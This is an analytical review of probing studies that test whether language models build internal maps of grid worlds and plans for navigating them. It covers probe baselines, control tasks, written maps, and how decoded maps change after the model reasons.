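0.83W + 0.52(47 − W) + 1.00 + 0.99 = 0.724 × 49

This gives W ≈ 29, so about five walls lie inside the ring. Solving for W from the precision figures instead also gives 29. The ring rule would then miss five inner walls, the agent and the goal, for a score of 86%. On 11×11 boards the two methods give 59 and 60 walls, and the rule would score about 82%, compared with the probe's 75%. (At the other sizes, the recalls for walls and open cells are too similar for the method to give a reliable answer.)

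### Why the probe scores lower than the rule

The activations could still be informative despite this comparison, because the probe was not trained to maximise overall accuracy. Balanced training gives the one goal cell on a board as much total weight as all the open cells. Under this weighting, "open", "agent" and "goal" would be about equally good labels for any inner cell if the probe had no information about the board. The ring rule always labels inner cells "open" and is nearly always right.

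Balancing lowers the general probe's accuracy partly by producing wrong agent and goal labels. On a 7×7 board, the probe labels about eight cells as agent or goal, and two of those labels are correct. The six or so wrong ones reduce accuracy by 13 percentage points. If the probe had labelled those cells correctly, it would have scored about 85%, level with the ring rule. On a 15×15 board, wrong agent and goal labels reduce accuracy by seven to eight points, and correcting them would raise it to about 77%. Balancing therefore accounts for nearly the whole gap between the probe and the ring rule on the smallest boards and perhaps half of it on the largest, though it may also affect how the probe separates walls from open cells.

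Recall gives a fairer comparison between the probe and a rule that ignores the activations. Such a rule must give each inner cell the same label on every board of a given size. If it labels half the inner cells "open", a quarter "agent" and a quarter "goal", it will find about half the open cells, a quarter of the agents and a quarter of the goals. If agents, goals and open cells are spread over the board in the same way, the three recalls can add up to at most 100%. For the general probe they add up to 251% on 7×7 boards and 230% on 15×15 boards. Uneven placement could raise the limit. For example, if the agent and goal appeared only in the always-passable cells of a maze, a rule could reach about 150% by labelling the other inner cells "open". The probe's totals are still far higher, so the probe must be getting information about the board from the activations.

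### Whether the maps show the inner walls

Most of the excess comes from the agent and the goal. The evidence that the maps contain walls is much weaker, because the outer ring alone could account for most of the recall.

On 7×7 boards, the outer ring makes up 24 of about 29 walls, or 83%, and the probe's recall for walls is also 83%. On 11×11 boards, the ring makes up 40 of about 60 walls, or 67%, and recall is 68%. At the largest size, the ring's share is about 61% and recall is 67%, assuming the average board has half the inner walls of a maze. The ring's share would be lower if dense boards count for more in the test set. That is likely if the test set includes every step of an episode, because routes through mazes are longer and so add more steps.

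On an 11×11 board, the probe correctly labels about 41 walls, close to the 40 in the border ring, but the reported scores don't show which walls these are. If they include the whole ring, the probe finds only one of the 20 or so inner walls. It may instead miss part of the ring, because goal and agent labels can spill over onto the border. If it misses eight ring cells, it must find about nine inner walls, almost half the obstacles that affect the agent's route.

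On an 11×11 board, the general probe mislabels about six open cells as walls, which lowers its precision. The ring rule would never make this error, so the probe must be doing something else. The errors might be inner walls placed in the wrong cells, or they might have nothing to do with the layout. Recall and precision for inner cells alone would show which explanation is right.

Arghal and colleagues conclude from the lower recall for walls that the model does not represent them in detail. The ring further weakens the case for detailed wall maps, since a recall of 67% may include very few walls that matter. Only the scores for the agent and the goal clearly depend on the particular board. Overall accuracy and wall recall might hardly change if the activations came from another board of the same size.

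### Control tasks

Researchers have long worried that a probe's success may reflect what the probe can learn by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (John Hewitt and Percy Liang, 2019) addresses this for probes of grammatical properties such as parts of speech. Its control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with high accuracy but low selectivity may owe much of its success to memorisation.

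The closest equivalent for a grid is to give each coordinate pair a random label that stays the same on every board, so that (2,3), for instance, is always "goal". A high score on this task would have shown that an MLP probe can memorise a fixed layout from coordinates alone, which is enough to reproduce an outer wall.

A harder control would shuffle the cells of every board in the same way, so that, for example, the content of (2,3) always moves to (5,1). The shuffled boards contain the same information as the originals, but neighbouring cells are no longer adjacent. If the probe decoded the shuffled boards as well as the real ones, its capacity to learn arbitrary mappings would be enough to explain its success, and the maps would be poor evidence that the model's activations have a spatial format.

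Arghal and colleagues rule out simple memorisation by testing on new boards, and they compare two kinds of probe, three layers and two training schemes. For the maps, however, they report no control task, no probe that receives only coordinates, and no probe on a network with random weights. Li and colleagues included the random-weights control in their Othello study. It matters here because even an untrained network's attention mixes information from the board into later tokens, and a large probe might recover some of it.

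To test how much of a decoded map is specific to its board, a researcher could give the existing probe the activations from one board and score the resulting map against a different board of the same size and density. Recall for the agent and goal should fall sharply. If overall accuracy and wall recall stay about the same, the probe was mostly reproducing what all such boards have in common. Any drop would measure how much it had learned about the particular layout. Arghal and colleagues have published the trained probes, the test activations and the matching boards, so this control would not require training a new probe or running the language model.

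## Other ways of describing the environment

Arghal and colleagues showed GPT-OSS-20B every board as a grid of symbols. They reflected, rotated and transposed the boards and swapped the agent's start with the goal, and none of these changes significantly affected the model's behaviour. But they never described the same board in a second format, so their probes may depend on the wording of the prompt. A map of the layout itself should persist when the wording changes, and the model should be able to form it without ever receiving the whole layout at once.

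### One board in six formats

Martorell (2025), in *From Text to Space*, varied the format of the environment description given to Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer language model from Meta. The environment is a 5×5 grid without walls. The agent starts at least two steps from the goal and has ten moves to reach it. A move counts as correct if it reduces the Manhattan distance to the goal.

The six formats contain the same information and fall into three classes. Cartesian formats give the coordinates of the agent and the goal, either in JSON (a standard notation for structured data) or in chess notation. Topographic formats show the board as a grid of symbols or words. Textual formats describe the board in prose, row by row or column by column.

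The format strongly affected how often the model reached the goal, which it did in 66% of trials with JSON, 30% with the symbol grid, and under 20% with the word grid or the description by columns. A much larger model, Llama-3.2-90B, succeeded in 98% of trials with JSON. Martorell lacked the memory and computing power to probe the larger models, so the probing results come from a model that often fails at the task.

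Martorell decoded the board by averaging each layer's activations over all input tokens and fitting a linear regression from this average to 50 numbers. Twenty-five mark the agent's cell with a 1 and every other cell with a 0, and the other 25 do the same for the goal. Each cell has its own weights, so the regression can produce maps that Arghal and colleagues' linear probe cannot.

Martorell scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. On held-out examples, predictions from every layer were better than those from regressions trained on shuffled boards. R² peaked around layer 5 for the Cartesian and textual formats and around layer 10 for the topographic ones. The topographic formats may peak later because the model has to work out the coordinates from a symbol's place in a grid,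 whereas a JSON prompt states them.

These results are weaker evidence of a map than they may seem. The average includes the tokens that describe the board, which Arghal and colleagues deliberately avoided. Martorell also ran only 50 trials per format, with three to ten moves each, which gives between 150 and 500 examples. The regression had 4,096 inputs, so it could memorize these examples, and R² on the training data was always 1. Moves from the same trial share a goal and much of their text, so the held-out scores may be inflated unless the split kept whole trials together. Martorell does not report whether it did.

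### Testing the regression on another format

A regression trained on one format failed on the others, with R² so far below zero that Martorell cut off the plot's colour scale at −15. R² fell much less between formats of the same class, such as JSON and chess notation. In the last layer, the other format of the same class always gave the second-best score, but only the training format did significantly better than the shuffled control. Martorell concludes that the model's representation of the grid is mostly specific to the format.

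The collapse could also have a less interesting cause. (This argument is not in the paper.) Suppose the activation in every format is

h = m + Bs

where s is the 50-number description of the board, B is the same for all formats, and m depends only on the format. A regression trained on JSON learns to undo B and to subtract the m that belongs to JSON. On a symbol grid m is different, so the regression makes the same constant error on every board.

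A constant error alone can make R² very low. If the agent is equally likely to be in any of the 25 cells, each target number has a variance of 0.04 × 0.96, or about 0.038. A constant error of 0.78 squared is 0.61, about 16 times the variance, so R² is about 1 − 16 = −15. The test would therefore fail even if the model stored the board identically in both formats. Subtracting each format's average activation before applying the regression would remove this error. If R² stayed low after that, the model would really be storing the board differently in the two formats.

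### What tests on single units can show

Martorell also looked for individual units that track the same feature in all six formats. A unit is one of the 4,096 numbers in a layer's activation, and the model has 131,072 units across all its layers. For each format, Martorell tested whether each unit's activation at the start of the model's answer correlated with the feature. About 6,500 units would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so Martorell used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests.

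| Feature | Units that pass in all six formats | Where most of them are |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in one particular cell | 0 | – |
| Agent's x coordinate | 448 | Middle and deep layers |
| Agent's y coordinate | 258 | Earliest layers |
| Agent next to the border | 373 | Layers 8–18 |
| Chosen move is correct | 286 | Layers 12–22 |

The overlap between formats is very unlikely to be due to chance. When Martorell shuffled the units within each layer before comparing formats, only 12 units met the criterion for correct moves, compared with 286 without shuffling.

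A unit can pass the test while tracking its feature only loosely. A correlation of about 0.4 is enough to pass with 150 examples, and about 0.22 is enough with 500, so the feature may account for as little as 16% of the variation in the unit's activation in the first case and 5% in the second. The correction also treats successive moves in a trial as independent examples, although the agent's position changes by at most one cell from one move to the next.

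A unit could pass the test for x without representing the agent's position. At the start of its answer, the model is about to choose one of four move words, which are the same in every format. An agent in the leftmost column never needs to go left, and an agent in the rightmost column never needs to go right. If the agent and the goal are placed at random, the correlation between the agent's column and the horizontal direction of the goal (−1 for left, 0 for the same column, 1 for right) is −0.63. A unit whose activation only reflects that the model is about to answer RIGHT could therefore correlate with x in all six formats. Comparing only moves where the model chose the same word would rule this out.

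The y units may reflect the wording of the prompt rather than the spatial layout. In some layers, more than half the units correlate with a spatial feature in only one format. Martorell suspects that most of these only reflect the prompt's wording, because they are most common in the early layers, which are closest to the input. The y units are also concentrated in those layers.

Martorell found no units tied to a single grid square and takes this as a sign that the model does not recognise particular locations. A rat's brain, by contrast, has place cells, which fire when the animal is in one spot. But the test covers only single units. A model can represent "the agent is at (2,3)" as a pattern over many units, and Martorell's own regressions test for such patterns.

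### Silencing the shared units

Martorell then set the 286 correct-move units to zero while the model navigated with JSON prompts. The model succeeded in 55% of trials, compared with 59% for the intact model, with 100 trials each. When Martorell silenced the units tied to the agent's position, the model succeeded in 62% of 50 trials.

A difference of four points means little with so few trials. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 18 points to a gain of about 10, and the intact model itself scored 66% with JSON in the main experiment. The result rules out a large dependence on these units but not a moderate one.

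Even a precise null result would not rule out that the model uses its map, because the silenced units are only 0.2% of the total and Martorell suggests that units specific to JSON are enough to solve the task. To test this, Martorell silenced every unit that correlated with correct moves in JSON, but these made up 59.7% of the model, which could no longer produce coherent answers. Silencing only the units in layers 12 to 22 did not help. Because the model could no longer write JSON, the test cannot show whether it had also lost its map.

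The correct-move units were also more active, on average, for 200 everyday questions about space than for 200 questions about other subjects. The position units showed no such difference. Martorell infers that the correct-move units process spatial information in general, though the two sets also differ in topic and vocabulary.

### A map that no prompt contains

All six of Martorell's formats describe the whole board in the prompt, so a probe may only be recovering information already in the prompt. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, removed this possibility by putting the information into the model's training instead. They scattered 1,024 places at random over a 100×100 km grid of roads and gave each a new name. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on sentences that give the distance and compass bearing from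 one place to another, but never coordinates.

After training on 80% of the pairs, the model predicted the distances of the remaining pairs with an average error of 0.11% and their bearings with an error of 0.79%. With 40% of the pairs, the errors were 2.63% and 5.36%. The descriptions are "local" only in that each covers two places. If the dataset includes every pair, training on 40% of them still provides about 400 distances and bearings for each place. One distance and one bearing from a known location are enough to fix a point on a plane.

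Xia and colleagues looked for a map by giving the model only a place's name and training an MLP probe to predict the place's coordinates from the last layer's activation. They tested the probe on places it had not been trained on. They also trained the model on shortest routes, written as directions such as going east on a named road for 3 km, and probed for the agent's position after each step. The table gives the average error.

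| Training of the model | Error for a named place | Error during a route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 km | 30.4 km |
| Distances and bearings | 1.2 km | – |
| Routes only | 11.3 km | 4.7 km |
| Distances and bearings, then routes | 3.5 km | 3.0 km |

Always guessing the centre of the grid would give an average error of 38.3 km, so the probe learns nothing useful about named places from the untrained model. The 1.2 km error is strong evidence of a map because a random name gives no hint of a location, the probe was not trained on the place, and the same probe fails on the untrained model. The errors during a route are harder to interpret because the directions name the roads, and each road has a fixed coordinate.

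The model's navigation was less reliable than the probe results suggest. When Xia and colleagues asked for routes between pairs of places that had appeared in training routes, but never together, 83.6% of the answers matched the shortest path exactly. They then altered one step in each of 10,000 correct answers, as if the agent had made a detour. When they replaced the road in that step, the model chose a road it could reach only 11.9% of the time, and its routes ended 27 km from the destination on average. When they reversed the step's direction instead, its routes ended 56 km away.

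A probe error of 3 km is small on this map but large for choosing a road, because parallel roads are 1 km apart. The model recovered best at points where training routes often turned, and Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that its knowledge of the roads is fragmented. A model that mostly follows familiar routes can thus still have an accurate map of places. The model also lost its general language ability in training, so we may learn little from its map about what an ordinary pretrained model does with a grid in its prompt.

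### Directions built from described relations

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) studied a small Llama 3.2 model without changing its weights. They used short descriptions such as "The cup is above the table," with 61 objects and six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly from the activation at the end of the sentence. However, the sentence names the relation, so the probes could succeed even if the activation retained only that word.

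How the relations fit together is a better sign of spatial structure. In a map, left should be the opposite of right, and "above and to the left" should be roughly the sum of "above" and "left". Tehenan and colleagues compared these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. At layer 24, the sum of two simple relations had an average similarity of 0.40 to the matching diagonal relation. This rose to 0.99 after the researchers projected the activations onto the few directions in which the relations vary most.

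A similarity of 0.40 means that the sum accounts for only 16% of the squared length of the diagonal's vector. The close fit, by contrast, is in a small subspace that the researchers selected because it separates the relations, and vectors line up more easily in fewer dimensions. Repeating the analysis with unrelated words would show how much of the fit comes from the projection. The full space does have some structure, since "left" and "right" are nearly exact opposites there at layer 24 (0.96), although "in front" and "behind" are almost unrelated (0.11).

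Tehenan and colleagues also added the vector for a relation to the model's activation and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the added relation in 446 of 600 cases, or 74.3%. The method always worked for above, below and left, but in only 5% of cases for behind. The vectors clearly affect the answer, but a vector could do this by making the word "left" more likely, without moving the object in the model's layout. A question about a third object could distinguish these two explanations. If the vector moves the cup to the left of the table in the model's layout, and a lamp stands to the left of the cup, the model should also place the lamp to the left of the table.

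### Grids with hidden cells

Arghal and colleagues originally planned to also study partial observability. They covered the board with fog and revealed the cells within three steps of the agent, unless walls blocked the view. Revealed cells stayed visible, and the model received its past positions and moves along with the whole conversation.

GPT-OSS-20B handled this badly. It backtracked for no reason, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Neither higher reasoning effort nor access to its earlier reasoning helped. GPT-5.1-Thinking, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, also backtracked and entered known dead ends, although the researchers did not see it walk into walls. In their reasoning, the models considered the next step from the current cell and almost never what they had done before. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics and code does not carry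 over to exploring mazes. They give no failure rates. They dropped the setting because they could not tell whether the models lacked ability or lacked interest in the goal.

Revealed cells stayed on the board, so the models did not need to remember any walls. Their failures must have come from how they used the layout and their own history, and a more accurate map of the visible cells would not necessarily fix this.

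Hidden cells would still make a stronger test of whether a decoded map shows what the model believes. When the prompt contains the whole board, the model has no reason to hold a different view of it. On the following invented board, where * marks a hidden cell, it has one:

```
  0 1 2 3 4
0 # # # # #
1 # * # * #
2 # _ A _ #
3 # # # # #
4 # # # # #
```

The text is the same whichever of the two hidden cells contains the goal, so the activations are the same too. If both cells are equally likely, no probe can find the true goal more than half the time. But suppose that, over many such boards, the decoded map shows the goal on the side the agent is about to move to. The model could not have copied this map from the prompt, and the map would predict the agent's moves despite misplacing the goal half the time.

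If the probe were trained on the true contents of hidden cells, it could learn where goals usually are, and its output could reflect that pattern rather than what the language model represents. Training it only on visible cells and then applying it to hidden ones would avoid this. The training boards should also include many where the shortest path starts by leading away from the goal. Otherwise, the probe might decode the planned move instead of the goal's location.

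### Maps that models write out

Researchers can avoid using a probe by asking the model for its map. In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models explore three connected rooms with 12 objects and, after every step, write a JSON map of where they thought each object was. The models had a 90° field of view, presented either as images or as text with rough directions and distances, such as "front-left" and "near". They could also ask for exact coordinates but rarely did, so they had to work out most positions by combining several views.

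The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The score for new objects measures how well the model placed objects when it first saw them. Stability is the share of later checks where an object's position had not become less accurate. The final map score combines positions, directions between objects, and the way each object faces.

| Model and input | New objects | Stability | Final map | Pull towards old positions |
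|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, text | 86.8% | 67.6% | 80.0% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, text | 88.2% | 67.7% | 81.4% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.2, images | 72.4% | 56.4% | 32.2% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, images | 68.5% | 62.0% | 52.1% | 14.4% |

Even with text, an object's position on the map became less accurate at about a third of the checks. Exploration was also a weakness, as it was in Arghal and colleagues' experiments with fog. GPT-5.2 scored 72.0% on spatial questions after exploring the text world itself and 90.4% after reading a scripted explorer's record.

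A written map has practical advantages over a decoded one. It works for models whose activations are unavailable, and it gives each object a single position, whereas Arghal and colleagues' probe marks a dozen cells as the goal on a large board. But the model may work out the layout only when asked for a map, or write down something other than what guides its moves. A decoded map comes from activations that exist whether or not anyone asks for a map, but the probe introduces errors.

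Zhang and colleagues found signs that the models' written maps are incomplete records. The models answered about 95% of the questions correctly when given the true map, so the format can hold the information the tasks require. They did slightly worse when they had to write their own map first than when they answered directly. The researchers infer that the model's internal picture is better than the one it writes, but the extra writing could also have distracted the models or committed them to early mistakes. Across scenes, the accuracy of the final map correlated with success on the questions at 0.42 to 0.47 for text and 0.57 to 0.65 for images, so map accuracy only partly predicts performance.

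Models can benefit more from writing out a map when they are trained to do so. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *How Language Models Extrapolate Outside the Training Data*, trained models on grids up to 10×10 to write out a search of the board before giving a path. These models could plan on some larger grids, up to 20×20, where models trained to give only the path failed. Prompting alone did not have the same effect. The models wrote a tree of possible moves rather than a layout, so they planned as they wrote, whereas a decoded map needs a separate algorithm to find a path.

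Zhang and colleagues also created a situation in which a map should differ from the world for a reason. After the model had explored, they moved or turned four objects without telling it and let it explore again. They then measured whether its remaining errors pointed back to the old positions. Let b_old and b_new be the model's estimates of an object's position before and after the second exploration, and g the object's new true position. The measure is

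s = cos θ × exp(−|b_new − b_old|² / 2σ²)

where θ is the angle between the remaining error, b_new − g, and the direction from the new true position to the old estimate, b_old − g. The second factor shrinks as the estimate moves away from its old value, and σ is the model's typical error for objects that stayed put. Suppose an object moves from (2,2) to (6,2) and σ is 1. A new estimate of (3,2) gives s = 0.61, because the error points straight back to the old position. An estimate of (6,3) is also wrong, but gives s = 0.

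Unbiased errors would average out to zero, and the last column of the table shows that they did not, especially with images. With images, the models also repeated the old facing direction of turned objects in 69% (GPT-5.2) and 51% (Gemini 3 Pro) of cases. This is weaker evidence of an outdated belief, because both models were poor at recognising which way an object faced and may have missed the change. Poor perception explains the position errors less well, since random misjudgements of distance would not favour the object's old position. Both models are proprietary, so outside researchers cannot check whether their activations also retain the old position. Repeating the experiment on an open model would let them compare the moved object's position in the model's written map with its position in a map decoded from the activations.

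## What changes after the model reasons

GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before each move. When it finishes, the chat template repeats the three tokens that came just before the reasoning. Arghal and colleagues decoded maps at both sets of tokens. Map accuracy fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it, while the next move became easier to predict. They suggest that as the model reasons, its representation shifts from the layout of the board to the choice of a move.

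### The map before and after reasoning

The conference poster by Arghal and colleagues gives the scores for each class. The scores before reasoning match those for 11×11 boards, so the comparison apparently covers only that size. The last column is not from the poster. It is an estimate of how many cells the probe gives each label, assuming 60 walls per board as calculated earlier.

| Class | Recall, before → after | Precision, before → after | Cells labelled, before → after |
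|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 68% → 68% | 87% → 75% | 47 → 54 |
| Open | 81% → 51% | 74% → 72% | 65 → 42 |
| Agent | 85% → 55% | 21% → 5% | 4 → 11 |
| Goal | 83% → 56% | 15% → 4% | 6 → 14 |

The 15-point drop in accuracy amounts to about 18 of the board's 121 cells, and nearly all of them are open cells that the probe now labels as something else. Recall for walls does not change. It was already close to what the probe would get by labeling only the outer ring of walls correctly, so the map may have contained little information about inner walls even before the model reasoned.

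Accuracy is a poor measure of how much information is lost, because balanced training makes the probe add "agent" and "goal" labels when the activations are vague. Recall is more informative when compared with the number of labels. Before reasoning, four "agent" labels included the agent 85% of the time. After reasoning, 11 labels included it 55% of the time, compared with 14% for 11 inner cells chosen at random. For the goal, 14 labels included it 56% of the time, compared with 17% at random. Some information about both positions therefore seems to remain, though this is less certain for the goal. An 11×11 maze of the usual pattern has 25 cells that are always passable. If the board generator puts goals only on those cells, labelling the same 14 of them "goal" on every board would also include the goal 56% of the time.

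### Decoding the next ten moves

To test whether the activations also contain a plan, Arghal and colleagues trained a second kind of probe, a plan decoder, to predict the agent's next ten moves. It takes the activations at the three template tokens, h₁, h₂ and h₃, from one layer and works as follows:

1. The decoder multiplies each activation by the same matrix W, which reduces it from 2,880 numbers to 1,024, and rescales the result to a standard mean and spread. This gives three shorter vectors.
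2. The decoder has ten query vectors, q₁ to q₁₀, one for each future move. It learns them in training, and they are the same for every board.
3. Each query assigns weights to the three shortened vectors and takes a weighted mixture of them. The decoder repeats this in one, two or four layers, which gives a vector z_t for move t.
4. A final weighted sum converts z_t into probabilities for UP, DOWN, LEFT and RIGHT.

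The decoder predicts all ten moves at once, so it can't use its guess for one move to predict the next. A decoder that predicted them one by one could guess RIGHT for the second move just because it had guessed RIGHT for the first and paths tend to go straight, even if the activations contained nothing about the second move.

However, it does not stop the decoder from working out a path. Suppose the activations contain only the goal's relative position, three columns to the right and two rows up. The decoder can then output RIGHT for moves 1 to 3 and UP for moves 4 and 5, using only the move number and the two distances to answer each query. On an open board this plan is perfect, even though the decoder computed it from a rough map.

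Arghal and colleagues argue that if the decoder were solving the navigation task, larger decoders should do consistently better, and the four-layer decoder does not do consistently better. But they had 3,000 training episodes, and the matrix W alone has 2.9 million weights, so a larger decoder could do worse because it memorizes more of the training data.

The targets are also the moves the agent went on to make, rather than plans in the ordinary sense. The model chose each one separately, with a new prompt and new reasoning. If a decoder predicts the fifth move correctly, the activations may contain a plan, or they may contain enough information about the board to predict what the model will choose four moves later.

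### Accuracy on the next move

Arghal and colleagues score the decoder by prefix accuracy, the share of episodes in which the first N predicted moves all match the moves the agent made:

A(N) = Pr[â₁ = a₁, …, â_N = a_N]

If the agent moves RIGHT, RIGHT, UP and the decoder predicts RIGHT, RIGHT, RIGHT, the episode counts as correct for N = 1 and N = 2 but not for N = 3. Guessing each move at random would give an accuracy of 0.25^N, which is 25% for one move and about 0.1% for five.

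| Decoder | Next move, before reasoning | Next move, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 45.5% | 50.6% |
| Two layers | 41.5% | 66.5% |

The two-layer decoder improves by 25 points, far too much to be chance. The one-layer decoder, which is the better of the two before reasoning, improves by only five points, little more than one standard error with 300 test episodes. So the size of the change depends heavily on the decoder, and Arghal and colleagues base their main comparison on the two-layer decoder, which shows the larger change.

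A score above chance before reasoning could mean that the model's move is already partly determined. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tests for this kind of early decision on yes-or-no questions, using a probe at the last token before the reasoning. In a grid world, the score could have a simpler explanation, because the rough positions of the agent and the goal are often enough to guess the next move.

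Some improvement is also unavoidable. If the goal is up and to the right on an open board, UP and RIGHT are both optimal, and the model may choose either one because it samples its reasoning with some randomness. The choice is settled in the reasoning text, so the activations before it can reveal at most which move the model is more likely to choose.

### A better baseline for longer plans

The two-layer decoder does better with activations from after reasoning for prefixes of up to four moves, and with activations from before reasoning for longer prefixes. Arghal and colleagues infer that reasoning makes the model represent its next move more clearly and its longer plan less clearly. At five moves, though, the better score is only 7.3%, which looks impressive because the baseline is 0.1%.

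That baseline is too low, because shortest paths repeat moves. In a maze of the usual pattern, an agent that starts on an always-passable cell must take its first two steps in the same direction to reach the next such cell. Guessing RIGHT, RIGHT is then correct about 25% of the time, four times the 6.25% that the formula gives. In a five-move path with one turn, three of the four moves after the first repeat the previous move.

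Suppose that each of the four directions is equally common as a first move and that the agent repeats its previous move with probability r. Always guessing RIGHT for N moves is then correct with probability

0.25 × r^(N−1)

The next table compares this rule with the two-layer decoder. Here r = 0.73 is chosen to fit the decoder's scores, not measured.

| Moves | Random guessing | Always RIGHT, r = 0.73 | Decoder, before reasoning |
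|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 41.5% |
| 5 | 0.10% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| 6 | 0.02% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| 7 | 0.006% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

If the agent repeats about three moves in four, a rule that doesn't use the activations does as well as the decoder on long prefixes. The decoder's scores for five or more moves would then not be evidence of a plan, but its score for the next move would be unaffected.

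The same calculation casts doubt on the reversal. After reasoning, the decoder predicts the next move correctly 66.5% of the time. Simply repeating that prediction would give the first five moves correctly in 0.665 × r⁴ of episodes, which is more than 7.3% whenever r is above 0.58. The post-reasoning activations would then support better five-move predictions than the decoder gets from either place, and the reversal would reflect how the decoder was trained. (This assumes that r is the same whether or not the first prediction is right, and that every episode lasts at least five moves.)

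Many episodes may not last that long. The average sequence in the test set has 4.93 moves, and Arghal and colleagues do not explain how they score a prefix longer than the episode. The size of the test set is also unclear. They report 300 episodes, but the unrounded score for the next move, 66.49%, does not match any whole number of episodes out of 300. It matches 127 out of 191, and two other percentages they report for the decoder also fit 191 but not 300. With 191 episodes, 7.3% is 14 episodes and 3.8% is about seven, so a few episodes could reverse the order again.

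A better baseline would find the most common sequence of N moves in the training episodes and predict it for every test episode. A second decoder, trained only on the true coordinates of the agent and the goal, would show how much of a plan can be predicted from a rough map. If the decoder trained on activations beat both, the activations would contain information about the route itself, such as a detour around a wall. The published episodes are enough to compute both baselines.

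The decoder also predicts how many moves an episode will last. It is correct in 15.7% of episodes before reasoning and 18.9% after, and half of its predictions are within one move. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has a coarse plan beyond the next move. They do not report the accuracy of always guessing five moves, which is almost exactly the average episode length.

### Distance to the goal

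Probes for the length of the shortest path show no such loss after reasoning. The table gives their average error in moves and their R².

| Probe | Error, before → after | R², before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 3.16 → 2.67 | 0.40 → 0.36 |
| Linear | 3.40 → 3.13 | 0.42 → 0.47 |

Arghal and colleagues point to the lowest probe error, 2.67 moves, and suggest that reasoning about the route gives the model a more accurate sense of the distance. But the probe with that error has the worst R² of the four, and the linear probe after reasoning has the best.

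The two measures disagree because R² depends on squared errors, so a few large misses count heavily. Errors of 1, 1, 1 and 9 moves have a lower average than four errors of 3.5, but their squares add up to 84, compared with 49. After reasoning, the MLP probe must be closer than the linear probe on most boards and further off on a few, perhaps those with very long paths.

Only the linear probe improves on both measures, and the improvement is small. Even so, the result does not fit well with a general loss of spatial information. Path length depends on the walls as well as the two endpoints, and the model does not need to know it to write a single move. The information about path length could come from the reasoning text, if the model counts steps there.

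### Why the map might get worse

A similar pattern appears with a different model and task in *Why2Speak* (2026), where Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to speak up in a conversation. Before reasoning, a probe could identify which of five kinds of situation the model faced with 50.6% accuracy. By the end of reasoning, accuracy had fallen to 33.5%, not far above the 29% that probes reached with shuffled labels. Meanwhile, probes became better at reading the decision itself, as measured by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "speak" case above a random "stay silent" case. AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through three-quarters of the reasoning, about what a classifier could get from the words of the prompt, and then rose to 0.976.

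This supports the idea that models move from describing a situation to deciding what to do. The comparison is between activations at two places in the text, one just after the board and one after the reasoning. Later text cannot alter the activations at the earlier place, so the model does not overwrite its map, although "reorganise" suggests that it does. Any map in those earlier activations is still available for later tokens to retrieve.

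The model may simply have no use for a map at the later place. Arghal and colleagues note that once the reasoning ends, the probability of the chosen move is close to 1. If the reasoning text already contains the move, the model has only to copy it, and it can retrieve it from the text when it writes the answer. This would explain why the best decoder predicts the next move only 66.5% of the time. If the model had shifted its representation at these tokens to the next move, a good probe should be able to read such a settled choice almost every time. (A weak decoder could also explain the low score.)

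Even a probe with a perfect score might detect only what the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, studied reasoning that mentions several candidate answers before reaching a conclusion. They trained two probes on the same activations, taken just before the model named a wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, one probe predicted the upcoming candidate with 96.6% accuracy, while the other predicted the final answer with 22.1% accuracy, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. Accuracy for the final answer rose mainly just before the model wrote it, from 39.3% four tokens ahead to 85.7% one token ahead.

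The result does not hold everywhere. In Qwen3-8B, on a different task and with a different probe, Han and colleagues found the final answer much easier to read than the next candidate. Also, in GPT-OSS-20B, a channel marker follows the template tokens, as the Hugging Face forum post *Errors in chat template compared to spec* shows, and then the opening of a JSON answer comes before the move. The signal of an imminent word may therefore still be weak at the tokens that Arghal and colleagues probed.

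The drop could also come from the probe. Layer 15 gave the best maps before reasoning, but another layer may be best afterwards. The reasoning text also varies from run to run, so the later activations may vary more and a probe may need more examples to learn from them. Arghal and colleagues do not say whether they trained a new map probe on the later activations or reused the earlier one. Reusing it could lower accuracy, as in *Why2Speak*, where a probe trained on short contexts did little better than chance on full conversations.

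### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The first step is to train new map probes at both places, in all 24 layers, with the same number of boards and enough examples that adding more no longer helps. If the gap closes, it was due to how well the earlier probes were fitted.

If it remains, an experimenter could change the text between the board and the later tokens. The table shows the expected accuracy of the map under two explanations, that reasoning itself displaces the map or that the map is merely unnecessary once the text contains the move.

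| Text after the board | Reasoning displaces the map | The stated move makes it unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own reasoning | Low | Low |
| The same reasoning with the chosen move deleted | Low | High |
| Only a statement of the move | High | Low |
| Irrelevant text of the same length | High | High |

The two middle rows distinguish between the explanations. The last row is a control for distance from the board. If the map is poor there too, distance is enough to weaken it. Training one probe on all four kinds of text would prevent differences in probe fit from affecting the comparison.

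Han and colleagues' design would test the next-move result. A model's reasoning may mention LEFT, then a wall in that direction, and end with UP. Just before the model writes LEFT, one probe could predict the direction it is about to mention, and another could predict its final move. If only the first probe succeeds, the direction it reads at that point is the next one the model will mention, not the move it has decided to make.

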